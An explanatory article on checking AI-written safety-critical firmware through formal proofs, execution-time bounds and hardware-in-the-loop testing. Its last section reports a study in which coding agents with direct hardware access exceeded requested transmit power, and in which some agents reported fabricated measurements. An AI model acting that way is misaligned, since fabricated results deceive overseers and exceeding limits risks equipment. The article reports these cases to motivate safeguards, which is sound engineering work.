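AdaCore sells GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-generated code with proofs of SPARK source code. The vendor's own account, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, advertises that the product "proves every line", but a SPARK proof can establish anything from the absence of run-time errors to compliance with a complete contract. A proof that the code has no run-time errors would not catch the reversed sign in the motor drive. A buyer would need to know which properties the tool proves and who wrote them.

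Models can now do much of the proving, so more of the remaining work is reviewing what the proofs claim. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, language models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs or left out assumptions about the inputs, and other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures. An engineer should therefore test a contract with a few worked cases, such as an error of −40 A, before trusting a proof based on it.

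### Proofs about a model of the code

GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, has tried to automate the whole process. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that the group's agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. On three existing codebases, they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

Lean proves statements about definitions written in Lean. For firmware in C or C++, the agents therefore also have to write a model of the code in Lean, and the theorems are about that model. If the model uses mathematical integers where the firmware uses 32-bit ones, the motor drive's overflow cannot occur in the model. A proof that the command always has the right sign would then be valid for the model but would not rule out the overflow in the firmware.

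The bugs are stronger evidence than the number of theorems, because a developer can confirm a bug in the real program. Keles (2026) similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people can easily review a bug report, while a claim about all possible behaviour depends on definitions that are hard to check.

An AI-written model of a program can differ greatly from the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the software that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading language models, such specifications scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

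The usual remedy is to translate the code with a tool that follows exact rules for every construct in the language. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the real program on the same large set of inputs and compare the results. For the clamp function, running both on all 160,001 permitted errors would take a moment and expose the overflow.

### Proofs about the compiled program

A proof about the binary, the instructions the processor executes, needs no separate model of the source code and holds even if the compiler has bugs. Such proofs used to be rare because even a short program compiles into thousands of instructions.

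Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes binary proofs that the company produced with the verification firm Theorem for 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Each test became a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks. The core of the Rocq proof checker verified the proofs.

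OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs, or some 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

A binary of 18,000 instructions is about the size of a small motor controller's firmware, so size alone may no longer rule out such proofs. But the proofs assume a single-threaded program on Linux that reads its input and exits, while motor-drive firmware usually runs without an operating system, responds to interrupts and never exits. The main property is also modest, since a reversed sign in the drive's code would not crash the program. In one case, Anthropic went further and had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library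 follows its published standard.

The security firm Zellic has worked on proofs for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish, including the standard library compiled into it. The approach works for any source language and for hand-written machine code. But as Keles points out, binary proofs still depend on descriptions of the processor and Linux, either of which could be wrong.

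### A helicopter under attack

The older full-scale example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its vehicles included a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers wrote flight software for the quadcopter in Ivory, a restricted language that compiles to C and rules out common memory errors, though this does not show that the drone will fly well.

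The engineers protected the helicopter's mission computer, which passes commands from the ground to a separate flight computer. They installed seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. Its developers had spent years proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as specified for every input. The engineers first put the existing Linux system into one isolated compartment, then moved critical parts into separate compartments. They did not verify everything that ran on top of seL4.

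During a flight in February 2017, the helicopter came under attack from malicious camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks disabled or took over some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

The key proof covered the seL4 kernel, including its source code, and its practical value was isolation. It did not cover the control law, so a reversed sign in the flight computer could still have crashed the helicopter. The example is encouraging for AI-written firmware because a small verified component protected a much larger unverified system. Building and verifying that component took far longer than the few weeks Anthropic needed, but the proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes.

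### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate several computers. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, such as in the functions that handle network messages and files. The rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

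AI-assisted testing has also found faults outside the verified code. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing any compressed file smaller than 1 GB returns the original. The blogger had a Claude agent test it over a weekend with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found faults in the Lean runtime, which the program depends on, and in an unverified parser.

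Proof tools can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an enormous position, Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled function returns the whole original. A proof that used both results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Proofs that rely only on Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, are safe from this fault because it was outside the kernel.

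In the motor drive, the `requires` line is one such edge. The proof assumes an error within 80 A, but the error comes from driver code and a sensor. If the driver reports microamps instead of milliamps, a true error of 1 A arrives as 1,000,000 and the guarantee no longer applies. The engineer can prove that the driver's values stay within the limit or have the code check them on every call. Neither would catch a wrong unit that gives values within the limit.

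WP also doesn't account for interrupts, because it treats a program as a single sequence of steps. It could prove that the slower code writes both current targets correctly and that the current loop uses them correctly, yet the loop could still run between the two writes and read one new target and one old one. The engineer has to rule this out separately, for example by disabling interrupts during the writes or by having the loop read a complete pair that the slower code swaps in with one instruction.

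A proof can show that the code writes "off" to the right output register, but not that the pin has the right polarity. A source-level proof also assumes that the compiler is correct and uses the same integer sizes as the verifier.

Keles would like engineers to stop using the label "formally verified software" and state exactly what a proof covers. For the repaired function, they might write, "For errors within 80 A, the C source of `voltage_command` does not overflow and returns the correct clamped voltage, assuming a correct compiler and 32-bit integers." This statement doesn't cover execution time, which the repair has increased because many 32-bit processors need a software routine to divide 64-bit numbers.

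## Bounding execution time

The repaired clamp function returns the right command, but the motor drive can't use a command that arrives after its deadline. The figure an engineer needs is the worst-case execution time, the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware, over all inputs and hardware states. Engineers can rarely determine it exactly. A measurement gives the longest time anyone has observed, which may be too low. A mathematical analysis gives an upper bound, which may be too high:

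longest observed time ≤ worst-case execution time ≤ proven bound

Code always finishes on time if the upper bound on its execution time is below the deadline. The longest observed time can't guarantee this, because a later run may take longer.

### Measuring the longest run

Engineers often time a routine by having it switch an output pin on when it starts and off when it ends, then measuring the pulse length. *Towards Industrial Application* (2026) times a motor drive's current-control routine this way. Because the routine runs on the real chip, the measurement includes actual memory delays. It also includes the time taken by any other interrupt that cuts in.

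A controller's average execution time can be well within the deadline even when some runs miss it. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) reports timings for a controller that drives a car at the limit of its grip, with a control period of 50 ms. The median run took 30.86 ms and 95% of runs took at most 41.25 ms, but the longest took 69.99 ms. In 62 of 6,315 periods, the new command was late and the system kept the old one.

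Even longer tests can miss rare overruns. Suppose the current loop overruns only when three independent events coincide, each occurring in one run in a thousand. The overrun would then happen once in a billion runs, or about once every 14 hours at 20,000 runs a second. A one-hour test would miss it 93% of the time.

Engineers often add a safety margin to the longest observed time, but they choose its size by judgement. Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis instead fits a distribution to the longest observed times and estimates the probability that a run will exceed a given limit. The estimate is useful only if the tests covered the inputs and hardware states that occur in real operation.

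Language models can make the tests more demanding. *ShadowProbe* (2026) describes a tool that has a model write several generators of slow inputs, measures how the running time grows with each, and keeps the best one. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025), Koh, Noller and colleagues trained a small model to infer which input conditions trigger an algorithm's worst case. Slower inputs raise the longest observed time, but that time still isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

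### Calculating a bound

Static worst-case analysis calculates a bound without running the program. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, present an open-source tool that does this for two inexpensive microcontrollers. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions that always run from first to last, and each edge is a jump, call or return from one block to another.
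2. Find a limit on how many times each loop can repeat.
3. Use a model of the processor to calculate the longest time each block can take.
4. Search for the slowest route through the graph that respects the loop limits.

Suppose part of the current loop takes 20 cycles to start, then averages eight readings at 12 cycles each, and ends in either a normal branch of 30 cycles or a fault branch of 90. The bound is 20 + 8 × 12 + 90 = 206 cycles. If no fault occurs during a test, the longest measured time would be at most 146 cycles.

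Loop limits are often the obstacle to bounding execution time. An agent might write a loop that waits for a sensor to signal that it is ready. The wait may take 2 µs in every test with a working sensor, but if the sensor's wire breaks, the loop never ends. Static analysis exposes this fault immediately because the loop has no limit.

A compiler can enforce such limits while the agent is still writing the code. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a compiler plugin that rejects a real-time function if it allocates memory, calls another function through a pointer, or contains a loop or recursion that the plugin cannot bound. Without hints from a programmer, the plugin bounded 142 of 220 loops in a standard set of benchmark programs. It also rejected a test program that waited for hardware in a loop. The plugin counts abstract units of work, so an engineer still needs a processor model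 to convert these to microseconds.

Hölscher and colleagues compared their bounds with the longest of five runs on real boards. The table shows four of the 37 programs on one of the chips, the ESP32-C6.

| Program | Longest observed (cycles) | Bound (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-compression transform | 2,288 | 2,590 | 1.1 |
| Matrix multiplication | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
| Sorting 100 numbers | 83,272 | 256,785 | 3.1 |
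| Finding the nth-largest number | 2,433 | 596,399 | 245 |

No run exceeded a bound that the tool reported as safe. The large ratios of bound to observed time may arise because the analysis counts paths that the program can never take, or because each program was tested on only one input, which may have been one that runs quickly. The table does not show which cause applies. A bound 245 times the observed time is of little use for choosing a processor, but an engineer can often tighten it by rewriting the code with simpler loops.

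On the other chip, the MSP430FR5994, the tool could not fully analyse some library routines that the compiler adds for arithmetic, so it marked eight bounds as unsafe. Measured times exceeded five of them. The worst of these was a bound of 527,119 cycles for a program that took 945 million. An engineer should check that the analysis covers the library routine that performs the 64-bit division in the repaired clamp function.

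### Caches, shared memory and several cores

Both methods work best when an instruction always takes the same time. A cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used code and data, makes the time depend on what ran before. On the ESP32-C6, simple arithmetic takes one cycle, but fetching code that is not in the cache takes 347 cycles. An 18 µs current loop lasts 2,880 cycles at the chip's 160 MHz clock speed, so nine cache misses would more than double its execution time.

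A test that runs the current loop repeatedly tends to keep the loop's code in the cache. In operation, communications code may push it out between runs. Static analysis tracks what must be in the cache at each point and assumes a miss for every other access. This gives a safe bound on a simple chip, but it can greatly overestimate the time. Engineers usually avoid the problem by putting the current loop in internal memory that needs no cache.

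On a chip with several cores, code running on one core can delay code on another by competing for the same memory. If the current loop makes 300 memory accesses and each can wait five cycles for another core, the loop takes up to 9.4 µs longer. Measurements taken while the other core is idle will not include this delay. A static analysis must either model everything the other core might do or assume the longest wait at every access. Complex processors also overlap and reorder instructions, so a cache hit can occasionally make the total time longer than a miss would. Hölscher and colleagues avoid these problems by supporting only simple chips with a single application core.

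### Response-time analysis

A bound for each task is not enough, because tasks interrupt one another. Response-time analysis calculates the longest time from when a task becomes ready to when it finishes. The basic formula assumes that each task has a fixed priority and that a higher-priority task can interrupt a lower-priority one at any moment:

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

- R is the response time of the task, and C is its own worst-case execution time.
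- The sum covers every higher-priority task j, with period Tⱼ and worst-case execution time Cⱼ.
- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the most times that task j can start while the lower-priority task is unfinished.

In the motor drive, the current loop needs 18 µs every 50 µs. The speed loop needs 120 µs every 1,000 µs and has lower priority. Because R appears on both sides of the formula, the engineer starts with R = 120 and substitutes each result back into the formula until R stops changing.

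| R going in | Runs of the current loop | R coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 120 µs | 3 | 120 + 3 × 18 = 174 µs |
| 174 µs | 4 | 120 + 4 × 18 = 192 µs |
| 192 µs | 4 | 192 µs |

The speed loop therefore finishes within 192 µs, well before its deadline at 1,000 µs.

Suppose a coding agent adds a logging call that lengthens the current loop to 45 µs in the worst case. The current loop still meets its own 50 µs deadline, but it leaves only 5 µs per period for everything else. The speed loop's 120 µs of work then takes 24 periods, or 1,200 µs, and misses its deadline. Together, the two loops would need 102% of the processor's time, so if the slow logging continued, the speed loop would fall further behind with every run.

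Average timings can hide missed deadlines. Suppose the logging call normally adds 2 µs, but adds 27 µs when its buffer is full, which happens for 2 ms in every second. The current loop then averages 20.05 µs, and the speed loop usually finishes within 200 µs but still misses at least one deadline every second. Each late update adds delay that reduces the speed loop's phase margin.

Amilon and colleagues' rule on outside calls would flag the logging call if the module's interface did not list it. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the timing analysis after each change, even one that seems unrelated to control.

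### Blocking calls and priority inversion

A blocking call makes a task wait, for example for a network message, a free buffer or a lock (which lets only one task at a time use shared data). Many driver functions accept a time limit, which bounds the wait. But a limit of 10 ms, which is reasonable for a display, is 200 control periods of the current loop.

Locks can also cause priority inversion, in which an urgent task waits for less important work. Suppose a low-priority logging task locks the drive's settings for 30 µs, and the speed loop then needs those settings. Before the logging task releases the lock, a medium-priority communications task interrupts it for 900 µs. The speed loop waits 930 µs before starting its own 120 µs of work, so it misses its deadline.

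The usual remedy is priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. The communications task can then no longer interrupt the logging task, and the speed loop waits at most 30 µs for the lock. Adding that wait to the formula gives a response time of 240 µs. FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small processors, applies priority inheritance to mutexes but not to binary semaphores, a similar kind of lock. If an agent uses a binary semaphore here, the code compiles and usually works, but the communications task can still delay the speed loop.

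The survey *ESBMC* (2026) notes that one task's worst-case execution time cannot establish the timing of a whole system, because of effects such as priority inversion and competition for shared resources.

### Data races and stack overflows

An interrupt handler cannot wait for a lock, because the code holding the lock cannot continue until the handler finishes. Programs therefore often protect shared data by briefly disabling interrupts. In the motor drive, the current loop takes 18 µs of its 50 µs period, so other code may disable interrupts for at most 32 µs at a time.

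Code that omits this protection may have a data race, in which the result depends on when the interrupt arrives. Suppose the drive keeps its fault signals as separate bits of one number. The slower code reads the number to clear an old warning. Before it writes the result back, an interrupt handler sets the over-current bit. The slower code then writes its outdated copy, which erases the over-current fault.

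Shared data is common in this kind of software. In the code-writing tasks that *RealEmbedBench* takes from real projects, a function depends on average on about four global variables.

*Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents Clover, a tool for finding such races. A conventional analysis first lists every place where the main program and the interrupt handlers read or write the same variable. A language model then looks for harmful sequences of these accesses, and a second model checks whether each one can happen. Across 141 programs with 381 known faults, Clover found 86.6% of the faults, and 92.3% of its reports were correct. Without the conventional analysis, it found only 43.3% of the faults.

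On the 18 programs based on real embedded systems, Clover found 78.6% of the faults, compared with 42.1% for the best conventional tool. These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model might do better. But Clover looks for conflicts over a single variable. The mismatched pair of current targets involves two variables, each of which the code reads and writes correctly, so even a perfect version of the tool would probably miss it.

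Interrupts can also cause a stack overflow. The stack is the memory that holds the local variables of every function that has started but not finished. Suppose the drive has a 1,024-byte stack, its ordinary code uses up to 500 bytes, and the current loop's interrupt handler uses 200. A new logging call that formats text raises the ordinary code's peak use by 400 bytes, so the peak is 900 bytes without an interrupt and 1,100 with one. The stack overflows only if the current loop interrupts the formatting near its peak stack use. On a chip without memory protection, the overflow silently overwrites whatever is next to the stack, which could be the accumulated error of a control loop.

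Testers commonly fill the stack with a known pattern and later check how much of it has changed, which gives the deepest use observed. A static tool instead adds up the stack memory used along every chain of calls and includes what interrupts use. As with timing analysis, the tool needs a limit on any recursion and a list of the functions each function pointer can call.

### Measurements of AI-written firmware

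The most direct timing figures for AI-written firmware come from Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*. They had GPT-4 write sensor and network tasks for FreeRTOS and ran them in the emulator QEMU. Three other agents looked for security flaws, suggested ways to speed up the code and checked it against standards. GPT-4 then revised the firmware.

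| Version | "Worst-case execution time" | Jitter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 12.8 ms | 345 µs |
| With the speed agent | 8.4 ms | 182 µs |
| With all three agents | 8.6 ms | 195 µs |

The improvement suggests that feedback helps a model write faster code. But Abtahi and Azim define worst-case execution time as the longest time observed over a number of runs, so 8.6 ms is not an upper bound. The paper does not give the number of runs.

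The figures also cannot be transferred to a physical board, because QEMU reproduces what instructions do but not how long they take on a particular chip, with its caches and memory delays. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that emulation cannot fully capture real timing, and plan tests on physical boards. The FreeRTOS function they used to measure time also counts operating-system ticks, which are often 1 ms long and too coarse to time a single run to within 195 µs.

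Their jitter figure is a standard deviation, which is a poor guide to the worst delay. If one run in 10,000 takes 10 ms longer than all the others, the standard deviation is only 100 µs.

The 4.55 ms measured on Lin and colleagues' drone is also an observed maximum, and Chen and colleagues ran their PLC tests in simulated time. None of these studies calculates a bound for AI-written firmware on a real chip.

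### Language models and timing proofs

*ZeroDVFS* (2026) describes using a language model to help predict how long an unfamiliar program will take to run, at a cost of about two cents per program. Such a prediction can help with planning, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will finish within the predicted time.

Research on proofs is more relevant to worst-case timing. Response-time formulas are theorems, and researchers have repeatedly found errors in published ones, particularly those for systems more complicated than the motor drive. Prosa, a library for the proof checker Rocq, lets a computer check the proofs of these formulas, but *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the lemmas in one paper can take several weeks. Its agents split a lemma into smaller goals and prove each one, with optional hints from a person. On 24 lemmas from the scheduling literature,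 the agents outperformed a general coding agent and earlier proof systems.

*PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) starts from analyses written in ordinary mathematical prose, which a model must first translate into Rocq. The system succeeded in 44.7% of cases, while prompting leading models directly did not work reliably.

These tools could eventually give engineers trustworthy formulas for unusual schedulers, but they do not supply the execution times that go into the formulas. Earlier work has connected Prosa to proofs about C code, but only for schedulers without interrupts, so it does not cover the motor drive.

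### Faults that a timing bound does not catch

Code can meet its deadline and still output a wrong command. Reversing the sign of the error in the motor drive barely changes the execution time, and the clamp function with the overflow runs faster than the repaired one.

A bound can also be wrong because the processor model is wrong. Hölscher and colleagues measured the cost of each instruction on real chips, but they warn that their tool cannot detect errors in the resulting model, which would affect every bound. Even a correct model may not match how the firmware sets up the chip. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) states that its time bounds assume a single thread, a fixed processor frequency and isolation from other programs. Suppose an agent halves the motor drive's clock frequency to save power. The current loop then takes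 36 µs and the speed loop 240 µs. The speed loop's response time more than quadruples, from 192 to 888 µs, because the current loop also interrupts it more times before it finishes.

The response-time formula covers only the tasks someone has listed. Interrupts from network hardware are easy to forget because they often belong to a driver library that neither the engineer nor the agent wrote. *Where the SRAM Goes* (2026) cites earlier work showing that bursts of network traffic can disrupt the deadlines of real-time tasks on small devices. If each packet triggers a 30 µs interrupt and packets arrive every 50 µs during a burst, the network and the original current loop together leave 2 µs per control period. The speed loop would then need 3,000 µs to finish, compared with 192 µs in the analysis that omitted the network.

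## Testing the real controller against a simulated plant

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the finished firmware runs on the real controller board while another computer simulates the plant in real time. Because the processor, its interrupts and its electrical inputs and outputs are real, a test can expose a network interrupt that the timing analysis left out, or an output pin with the wrong polarity. If a mistake in the code drives the current above 40 A, no hardware is damaged, because the current is simulated.

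### Two test rigs

| Part of the rig | Motor drive | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Board under test | The drive's controller board, without transistors or motor | The flight controller |
| Real-time plant model | Transistors, windings and load | Airframe, air and sensors |
| Signals from the board | Switching signals for the transistors | Motor commands |
| Signals to the board | Winding currents and rotor position | Rotation, acceleration, air pressure and satellite position |
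| Independent measurement | A recorder that timestamps every switching signal | A recorder on the motor outputs, and a log of the simulated aircraft's true position |
| Power cut-off | A relay in the board's supply | A relay in the board's supply |

MathWorks' *Field-Oriented Control (FOC) of PMSM Using Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Simulation* describes a motor rig of this kind. The controller board sends its real switching signals to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. The FPGA calculates how the transistors and motor would respond and returns signals for the currents and the rotor's position. A desktop computer starts the motor and logs the results.

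The plant model has to be fast because the current in the example drive changes by 0.24 A every microsecond. If the model reads the switching signals once per microsecond, its simulated current can be off by that much at every switch. An FPGA that reads them 200 million times a second reduces the error to about 0.001 A.

An airframe moves slowly enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. *RVAT*, a set of tools for testing flight software, runs ArduPilot or PX4 on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and connects it to a simulator. The tools also record how long blocks of code take to run. ArduPilot's *Simulation* recommends desktop simulation for most users and offers "Simulation on Hardware" for those who want to fly virtually with a real board.

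The signals a rig sends to the board determine which code the test covers. Some drone rigs send finished sensor readings as messages, which bypass the code that communicates with the sensor chips. Such a rig would miss a wrong control bit in that code. A rig has to imitate each sensor chip electrically to test that code.

The independent recorder can catch cases where the firmware logs that it switched the output off but the pin stayed on. The relay lets the rig restart a board that has stopped responding, so the relay should work whatever the firmware does.

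### Checking the rig first

A faulty rig can let faulty firmware pass, so the engineer tests the rig before testing the code. In the motor-drive rig, 24 V applied for 50 µs should raise the simulated current by 12 A. The engineer should also replay recordings from a real motor, because an agent that wrote both the firmware and the plant model may have made the same mistake in each, such as a wrong sensor scale.

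The rig's own delay also needs measuring. If the converters and the model add 5 µs, the loop loses 1.8° of phase margin at its 1 kHz crossover frequency. A 50 µs delay would remove 18°, and an engineer might retune a good controller to compensate for it.

MathWorks' procedure starts with the motor in open loop, so the measured current does not affect the command. The engineer averages the raw current readings to find the sensors' offset, enters it in the firmware, and only then closes the loop.

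Finally, the rig should run firmware with known faults, such as a reversed error sign. If that firmware passes, something is wrong with the rig or the tests.

*EmbedGym* checked its emulator by running 60 programs on physical boards with the circuits wired up. For each of 30 tasks, it used one program that had passed in emulation and one that had failed. On the boards, 59 of the 60 behaved as they had in emulation. All 30 passing programs worked, and 29 of the 30 failing ones showed the same bug.

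The exception was a compass program that read the sensor's x and y values but never its z value. According to the data sheet, the sensor holds its old readings until the processor has read all three values. The heading therefore froze in emulation. But the physical board had a clone of the sensor that does not hold its readings, so the faulty program appeared to work.

In this case, the emulator matched the genuine sensor, while the physical test used a clone and passed a program that should have failed. A company that tested with the clone could approve the program and then ship it with the genuine sensor. Test records should therefore include exact part numbers, and if a part comes from several suppliers, each supplier's version should be tested.

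The more dangerous error would be a program that passes in emulation but fails on the board. The researchers found none in a sample of 30, but the true rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. If 10% of passing programs failed on boards, a random sample of 30 would include no failures 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). These estimates apply only to tasks like the ones they sampled.

### From normal operation to the limits

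The first firmware tests cover normal operation and compare measurements with the written requirements. In the motor drive, for example, the current must settle within 1 ms after the target changes from 0 to 10 A.

The engineer then moves each quantity towards its limit. One sweep reverses the current at increasing magnitudes, in steps of 1 A, and exposes the original clamp function's overflow at 18 A.

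Conditions also need to be tested in combination, because the drive can tolerate either a 50 µH motor or one extra period of delay, but not both. Switching to a different motor on the rig only requires changing a number. Five values each for inductance, supply voltage, speed and load give 625 combinations, which take about 21 minutes at two seconds each.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026), a paper on automotive software, defines each fault by its type, location and time. The types include stuck, noisy, drifting and delayed signals. The injector alters signals as they pass between the controller and the simulator, so the firmware under test needs no changes.

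The tester needs a baseline. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) records a fault-free "golden run" and compares it with runs in which a fault occurs. A language model writes the fault cases, which can save work, but the tester still has to get the correct response to each fault from the requirements.

| Fault | How the rig causes it | What the motor drive should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | It freezes one winding's current signal | Switch off once the three currents no longer add up to about zero |
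| Lost message | It discards incoming speed commands | Keep the last target for a stated time, then stop |
| Brown-out | It lowers the board's supply voltage for 1 ms | Keep the transistors off through the reset and wait for a new start command |
| Clock drift | It supplies a clock signal that runs 1% slow | Stay stable and keep communicating |
| Delayed interrupt | A test build of the firmware blocks interrupts for a chosen time | Update on time or switch off |

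The result of a fault-injection test depends on when the fault is injected. When the motor holds a load still, its winding currents are constant, so a frozen current signal remains correct until the load changes. A tester who stops the run before then will conclude that the drive missed the fault, although there was nothing to detect yet. Injecting the same fault during start-up may also trigger different code.

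A brown-out tests the board as well as the program. During a reset, the processor typically stops driving its output pins, and resistors on the board determine whether the transistors stay off. Source code analysis does not cover those resistors.

Small clock errors can have large effects. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 0.5% timer error can make a receiver reject a radio's packets, even though the firmware builds and runs normally. A 1% error would barely affect the motor drive's current loop. But if the code measures speed by counting pulses per control period, the speed measurements of two drives whose clocks differ by 1% could differ by 30 rpm at 3,000 rpm. If the drives moved the same belt, they would pull against each other.

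Delaying an interrupt exposes a conflict in the drive's requirements. Under the timing analysis, other code can block interrupts for up to 32 µs, but a timer switches the drive off after 60 µs without a new reading. If the handler resets that timer when it runs, a 15 µs delay leaves a 65 µs gap between resets and stops the motor. The engineer must either shorten the blocked periods to less than 10 µs or raise the 60 µs limit.

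The rig can also search for the mismatched pair of current targets. The speed loop and the current loop often take their timing from the same clock, so the current loop's interrupt may arrive at nearly the same point in the speed loop's code every time and never fall between the two writes. The test can therefore shift the interrupt by one processor cycle at a time. On a 160 MHz chip, one control period contains 8,000 cycles, so the whole search takes eight seconds with one run of the speed loop per position. The test has to change both targets on every run and record which pair the current loop used.

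Faults can start inside the processor too. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig for self-driving software that delays sensor data and flips individual bits in processor registers while the software runs. Flipping a high bit in the motor drive's accumulated error would show whether the code limits that total.

The recorder should time every update during all these tests. At 20,000 updates a second, an hour contains 72 million updates, and a log that records only one in a thousand would almost certainly miss a single late one. If the longest recorded time exceeds the calculated bound, the timing analysis is wrong.

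### Moving to a restrained machine

The next step replaces the simulated plant with a real machine that is physically restrained. *Implementation of an Electric Drive Digital Twin* (2026) describes a large test bench that couples a motor to a second machine, which acts as its load. The bench has two test positions, one for torques up to 3,500 Nm and the other for speeds up to 23,000 rpm. It also controls the motor's temperature and measures its noise and vibration.

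The bench's network carries signals at up to 10,000 samples a second, or one every 100 µs. In the example drive, the current can rise from 20 A to 40 A in 83 µs, so the transistors could fail between two samples. That drive would need a faster recorder close to the transistors.

A current limit on the power supply gives limited protection, because drives usually have capacitors next to the transistors, which can deliver a large current before the supply reacts. Lowering the voltage is more effective. At 6 V, the current takes 333 µs to climb from 20 A to 40 A, four times as long as at 24 V, so a separate protection circuit has more time to act. The engineer raises the voltage only after the drive has passed its tests at the lower one.

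Testing with real motors can also reveal that the controller relies on information it won't have. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) tests a controller with real reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Simulations often let the controller read every quantity in the wheel, but real motor drivers may not report them all. The researchers can also imitate a dead wheel by disconnecting its power stage, or a weak one by scaling down the command before it reaches the motor.

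A drone's first powered tests take place without propellers, to check which motor responds to each command and whether the kill switch works. DeCamp's drone lost two propellers because he had not yet made these checks. The drone can then run with propellers in a frame that holds it down. But the held airframe does not tilt when the controller tries to correct it, so the accumulated error keeps growing and the motors may run to their limits. This test can check direction, vibration and the kill switch, but it gives little evidence about stability in free flight.

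### When a coding agent operates the rig

Shah and colleagues studied agents that operate a hardware bench themselves. Six models built radio links using transmitters, a small battery-type device called a tag, and measuring instruments. Each model attempted four tasks both as an ordinary coding agent with direct access to the hardware and as an agent that could reach it only through LoopHIL, a set of tools with built-in limits and automatic checks.

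Agents with direct access transmitted at up to roughly 80 times the requested power (about 19 dB above it). With LoopHIL, every run used the requested power because the software refused commands outside the limits. Agents also completed 19 of 24 runs with LoopHIL, compared with 13 with direct access. The tools and expert notes that came with LoopHIL probably explain much of that gain. Each model attempted each task only once per method.

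Some agents reported results they had not measured. This happened in seven runs with direct access and four through LoopHIL, all with the two smallest models. The agents wrote the expected result into the output or generated the "measurement" in software. The researchers caught this by decoding the recordings themselves and checking whether the radio had made them.

When Shah and colleagues also asked the agents to reduce the tag's power consumption, the number of models that completed the hardest task through LoopHIL fell from five of six to one. The extra work used up time, and some changes shifted the tag's timing. Like the clone compass sensor, LoopHIL's checks were too lenient. They accepted larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so an agent could break the link and still see a pass.

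Laboratories that let agents run expensive equipment have adopted similar precautions. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the user and the agent first agree on an allowed range for every setting, based on what the equipment can sustain, which is usually less than its absolute maximum. Ordinary software then rejects any experiment with a setting that is missing or out of range. It does not replace missing settings with defaults, because a default could hide the agent's mistake.

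*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and enforcing limits in firmware or the existing control system. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) applies this approach to a machine that coats mirrors. The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operator's panel. The researchers have not tested the safeguards against deliberate attempts to break them. The interlocks protect the machine but do not check the mirror's quality.

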